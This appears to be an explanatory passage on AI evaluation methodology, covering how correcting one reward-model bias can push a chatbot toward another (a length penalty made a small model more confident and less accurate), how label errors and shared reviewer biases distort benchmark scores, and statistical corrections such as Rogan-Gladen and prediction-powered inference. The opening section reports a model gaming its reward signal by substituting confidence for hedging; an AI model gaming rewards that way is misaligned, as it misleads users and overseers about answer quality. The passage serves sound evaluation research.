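When training corrects for one of the reviewers' preferences, the chatbot may learn another way to score highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for long answers, and repeated each setting four times.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
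|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty left both unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

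Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models score confident answers higher. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise correct answers that express uncertainty. The explanation may not fully account for the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is.

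Developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can work well with one starting chatbot and badly with another, because training depends on which answers each chatbot tends to produce.

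Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on reward models. When they pooled answers to many prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*N* selection compares answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, the four newer reward models they tested favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

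A survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which correcting one trait leads the model to rely on another. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used counterexamples to retrain reward models but tested them only on fixed pairs, so it can't rule out substitution either. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose also targets a single trait, so it could lead to substitution.

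Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot, or at least for best-of-*N* selection, with two or more starting models. Developers should then measure whether the answers improved and whether their length, confidence and sycophancy changed. These measurements would have exposed the overconfidence in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment, but a bias could still move to a trait that nobody measured.

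## How do label errors distort reported scores, and can the scores be corrected?

Errors in an answer key change the score of every model tested against it. Random errors pull scores closer together, and evaluators can correct for them fairly easily. When a model makes the same errors as the labelers, its score rises, and correcting this requires information from outside the labels.

### When the errors are independent

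Suppose a model sorts items into two categories with a true accuracy of *a*, and reviewers mislabel a share *e* of the items at random. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right. It also scores when both are wrong, because with only two categories, two wrong labels always match:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 82 percent. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from five points to four and is harder to detect. If each model gets its own random set of items, the evaluator needs about three times as many items to detect the lead as with perfect labels.

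An evaluator who knows *e* can reverse the calculation with *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which turns 86 percent back into 95.

Label errors also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1 percent of its labels are right. A perfect model would score about 97 percent, and a model could score well above that only by matching wrong labels. The estimate is rough because it comes from one listener who checked 197 clips, but the best model scores only 86.13 percent, well below the limit.

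### When the model shares the reviewers' errors

If the model and the reviewers tend to be wrong about the same items, the score depends on the overlap:

measured accuracy = 1 − model's error rate − *e* + 2 × (share of items that both get wrong)

The table again assumes that 10 percent of the labels are wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 90% |
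| Errors independent of the reviewers' | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Errors independent of the reviewers' | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Half of its errors match the reviewers' | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Copies the reviewers' errors exactly | 90% | 10% | 100% |

A model that copies the reviewers' errors scores ten points higher than a model that is always right. Much less overlap can change a ranking. The 90 percent model scores higher than the 95 percent model once it shares more than three of its ten errors per 100 items with the reviewers.

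Label errors reversed the ranking of two LLM judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. The judges decided whether answers from HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and invented answers, matched the supplied evidence. On 240 answers, a cheap judge called JEV agreed with 87.5 percent of the benchmark's labels, and GPT-6 agreed with 86.7 percent. A team member rechecked the disputed answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. With the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8 percent and GPT-6 98.3 percent.

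Even the corrected scores may be slightly too high. Apart from a few controls, the team member rechecked only answers that at least one judge had apparently got wrong, and so would usually have missed a bad label that both judges matched.

### What "as good as human agreement" can mean

Developers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. Shared errors make this weak evidence of accuracy. Imagine reviewers who all have a misconception that affects 10 percent of items, and who each also slip at random on 10 percent of their labels:

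- Two reviewers agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of items.
- A judge that is always right agrees with a reviewer on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent.
- A judge that has the same misconception but never slips agrees with a reviewer on 90 percent.

The judge with the misconception agrees with humans more often than humans agree with each other, while the perfect judge agrees with them only as often. A score below human agreement is equally hard to interpret. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time and experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, but these figures don't show who was right when they differed.

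Formal tests of whether a language model can replace a reviewer have the same limit. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes several human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10 percent. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The test measures whether a model preserves the signal that reviewers share, which includes their shared misconceptions. In the example above, replacing one of three reviewers with the judge that has the misconception would raise average agreement from 82 to 87 percent.

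LLM judges can also favour particular systems even when their average agreement with people is high. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a multicultural benchmark of riddles, LLM judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80). But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors and were lenient on the strongest models. They jointly accepted 9.0 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. If people rejected 40 percent of a model's answers, accepting 9.0 percent of those would add 3.6 percentage points to its score.

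Claims that a model is better than people need even more care. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proposes a way to bound the probability that a model is more accurate than the average reviewer when nobody knows the true labels. It reports that some models had already passed this test at classifying sentiment and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Any such method must assume something about how errors are related, because agreement alone can't distinguish the two judges in the example.

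*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that claims of superhuman language understanding lack adequate grounds. It recommends that benchmark makers publish individual labels and explain how they calculated human performance. The choice of calculation can determine whether a model appears to outperform people. If reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time, a model with 90 percent accuracy is more accurate than the average reviewer but less accurate than a majority vote of five independent reviewers, which is right 94 percent of the time.

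### Accurate labels with misleading errors

Many evaluations compare two groups, such as the answers of two AI systems. The comparison can be badly wrong if label errors are more common in one group, even when the labels are very accurate overall. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated drug study of 10,000 patients, in which annotators read each patient's notes and record whether the patient had a bad reaction. The true effect of the new drug is 1.0 in log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.

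The first annotator flips 15 percent of labels at random. The second misses 25 percent of reactions to the new drug but only 1 percent of reactions to the comparison drug. The third misses 3 percent of reactions to the new drug and 30 percent of reactions to the comparison drug. The reaction rates in the table are calculated from the simulation's design.

| Labels | Accuracy | Reactions, new drug | Reactions, comparison drug | Estimated effect |
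|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Annotator 1, random errors | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2, systematic errors | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3, systematic errors | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. The other two have almost the same accuracy as each other, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The same would happen if the two drugs were two chatbots, the reactions were harmful answers, and reviewers missed more harm in the chatbot with the friendlier tone.

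Yang and Wang chose these error rates as an illustration, and rates as far apart as 25 percent and 1 percent may be rare. They also reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme, in which trained graders had scored children's essays. The programme's effect was 0.44 using the graders' scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 using scores from eight language models.

Random errors would explain some of this shrinkage. But if they explained all of it, the model whose scores correlated best with the graders' should have come closest to 0.44. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation (0.73), but Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to 0.44. The reanalysis can't show that 0.44 is right, since the graders may have had shared tastes of their own.

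### The Rogan-Gladen correction

LLM judges can grade thousands of answers cheaply, so a common design is to have a judge grade everything and people grade a small sample. The sample gives estimates of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The judge's overall pass rate is then:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

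Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this equation for the true rate in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and an observed pass rate of 62 percent, the corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42/0.70 = 60 percent.

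The correction is only two points here because this judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same errors would distort the scores of weaker and stronger systems more. A system with a true pass rate of 30 percent would appear to have a rate of 41 percent, and one with a true pass rate of 90 percent would appear to have 83 percent.

The denominator of the correction formula measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. When it is close to zero, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore recommend publishing a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the judged answers and the human-labeled sample. They also show how to divide the human labels between acceptable and unacceptable answers to make the interval as narrow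 as possible.

They tested the correction on six chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction moved the average bias close to zero, and the 95 percent intervals contained the human win rate at least 95 percent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank chatbots of similar quality.

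Measuring a rare problem requires an especially low false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1 percent of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan-Gladen formula when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The same calculation applies when a developer counts rare harmful answers from a chatbot.

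### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the sample that both labelled:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If the judge passes 62 percent of 10,000 answers, but passes 63 percent of a random sample of 200 where people pass 61 percent, the corrected estimate is 62 + (61 − 63) = 60 percent. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts poorly predict the human ones.

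The table shows how precise each method would be for the judge described above if it judged 10,000 answers, people labelled 200 of them, and the true pass rate were 60 percent.

| Method | Systematic error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | +2 points | 0.5 points |
| 200 human labels alone | None | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | Close to none | 3.5 points |
| PPI | None | 2.7 points |
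| PPI++ | Close to none | 2.5 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does no better here than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. PPI also uses the number of sampled answers that people passed.

This is a common result for judges of ordinary quality. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Using human labels to calibrate the judge, rather than to grade answers directly, would have saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a test with images. Lee and colleagues also found no judge good enough to save labels on Chatbot Arena, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

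In this example, the uncorrected judge's score is the closest to the truth on average, because its two-point error is smaller than the noise that any correction adds. But nobody can know that without human labels, and the same judge would score a system with a true pass rate of 90 percent seven points too low.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when those labels are few. To avoid this with normally distributed data, the correlation between the judge's labels and people's must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. With 27 labels, that is 0.2. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labels by restricting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range, which reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent.

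Developers also need fresh labels for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that confidence intervals come out too narrow if developers use the same data to train the predictor and to correct it. A developer who rewrites a judge's instructions until the judge matches 200 human labels should therefore use different labels to correct the judge's scores.

### When the human sample comes from other answers

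PPI and Rogan-Gladen make different assumptions about the labelled sample. PPI assumes that the average gap between people and the judge is the same in the sample as in the answers being scored. Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from an older system with a true pass rate of 30 percent. The judge would pass 41 percent of them, so PPI would subtract 11 points from the new system's 62 and report 51 percent instead of 60. Rogan-Gladen would still give 60, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

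Judges are often more accurate about some systems than others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
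| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that looked conclusive. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead threefold. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the rates differ between models. This is good advice, but it means developers can't label one sample and reuse it for every new model.

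### Both corrections preserve the reviewers' bias

In both methods, the "true" pass rate is the rate at which human reviewers would pass the answers. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also treats the human label as the truth.

For PPI, this follows from the formula. On average, the judge's pass rate is the same in a random sample as in the whole set, so the two judge terms cancel and leave the human pass rate.

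Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. Reviewers pass 95 percent of these, but they also pass 15 percent of the unacceptable ones because they like confident answers. They would pass 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 63 percent. A perfect automated judge would pass exactly 60 percent, but prediction-powered inference (PPI) would raise the judge's score by the three-point difference between it and the reviewers' score, and report 63 percent.

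The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same result. Measured against the human labels, the perfect judge appears to have a sensitivity of 90.5 percent and a specificity of 91.9 percent, so the formula changes its correct figure of 60 percent to 63 percent.

### Correcting for human error as well

In an October 2026 appendix, Choi and colleagues extend the approach to imperfect reviewers by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to people:

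true pass rate = (human pass rate − false-pass rate) / (human sensitivity − false-pass rate)

The false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable answers that reviewers pass. In the example, the corrected score is (0.63 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 60 percent. METR made the same kind of correction, with a false-pass rate of zero, when it divided by 68 percent.

Choi and colleagues also show how to recover the judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels. The method assumes that the judge and the reviewer err independently given the truth. Among unacceptable answers, the judge must be no more likely to accept those the reviewer wrongly accepted than to accept the rest. Among acceptable answers, it must be no more likely to reject those the reviewer wrongly rejected. Their experiments use multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they don't test this method.

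An example shows how much the assumption matters. The earlier judge passes 90 percent of acceptable answers and 20 percent of unacceptable ones, while the reviewers pass 95 and 15 percent. In the overlapping case, the judge passes every unacceptable answer that the reviewers pass, perhaps because both respond to the same confident tone.

| | Judge passes acceptable answers | Judge passes unacceptable answers |
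|---|---|---|
| True rates | 90% | 20% |
| Independent errors, human labels taken as the truth | 83% | 26% |
| Independent errors, after the correction | 90% | 20% |
| Overlapping errors, human labels taken as the truth | 91% | 13% |
| Overlapping errors, after the correction | 100% | 5% |

If errors are independent, the correction recovers the true rates exactly, but if they overlap, it makes a mediocre judge look excellent and gives rates further from the truth than no correction would. A developer who reused these rates would estimate a pass rate of 45 percent for a system whose true rate is 40 percent, and 75 percent for one whose true rate is 80 percent.

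Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often must evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated a correction that uses the older test's known error rates. The correction was accurate when the two tests erred independently but failed when their errors were clearly correlated. It failed in one case with a correlation of only about 0.4, calculated from the simulation settings. It could also give impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100 percent, when fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of patients had the disease. Strong AI systems may well have pass rates in that upper range.

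The distortion usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is. In a worked example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that catches 80 percent of cases appears to catch 96 percent when its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that comparisons between two tests were strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be comparing a judge trained on human preferences with one that runs code or looks up sources.

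### Judges trained on human preferences

A judge trained on human preferences probably violates the independence assumption, because it can learn the reviewers' tastes and then accept the same wrong answers they accept. This may apply to ordinary chatbots used as judges as well as to reward models.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides some indirect evidence from a test of a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on pairs where the worse answer was written more elaborately. Skywork chose correctly 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for JEV and 90.1 percent for GPT-6. On another benchmark, Skywork had been the best of the three at picking the best of four answers, although that sample had only 100 items. The experiment didn't include new human labels for the same pairs, so it can't show whether people made the same errors.

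Developers who want only a system's pass rate don't have to assume that the judge's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. PPI estimates the pass rate reviewers would give, however the two sets of errors are related, and developers can then use the reviewers' error rates to correct that estimate from 63 percent to 60. Independence matters when developers need the judge's own error rates, for example to choose between judges or to reuse one on a new system.

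Using several judges instead of trusted labels requires similar caution. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines multiple imperfect measurements, and *JABER* (2026) tracks whether agreement between people and AI reflects a correct label or a shared bias. Any such method must assume something about how errors are related, and a wrong assumption can badly distort the results. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge the same items ten times each. A standard method, which assumes that repeated verdicts are independent given the truth, underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 settings.

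Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten different judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored errors the judges shared. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to identify these errors.

### Where human error rates could come from

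The most direct way to measure human error rates is to have reviewers label items whose answers are already known. This works if reviewers make errors on those items about as often as on ordinary ones. Automatic checks, such as running code or searching a database, can serve the same purpose where they exist.

Choi and colleagues suggest using adjudicated examples, and Pinterest checks its language model against labels from policy experts and majority votes of three people. If the experts or the majority share a preference with ordinary reviewers, the estimated error rates will be too low.

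Estimating the reviewers' error rates also adds noise. With 200 ordinary human labels and no judge, the uncorrected human pass rate in the example has a standard error of 3.4 points and a bias of 3 points, for a typical error of 4.5. Correcting it with error rates measured on 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable known-answer items removes the bias but raises the standard error to 4.9, so the correction is barely worth making at that size. With ten times as many labels and known-answer items, the correction reduces the typical error from 3.2 points to 1.6.

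Reviewers' error rates may differ between systems, so the same correction may not suit every score. Suppose two chatbots each give acceptable answers 60 percent of the time, and reviewers pass 95 percent of the acceptable answers from both. One chatbot writes more confidently, so reviewers pass 30 percent of its unacceptable answers, compared with 15 percent of the other's. They would pass 69 percent of the confident chatbot's answers overall. Correcting that score with the 15 percent rate gives 67.5 percent, so the confident chatbot appears 7.5 points better than the other, even though they are equally good. To prevent this, developers have to measure reviewers' error rates separately on each system's answers, which multiplies the number of known-answer items they need.
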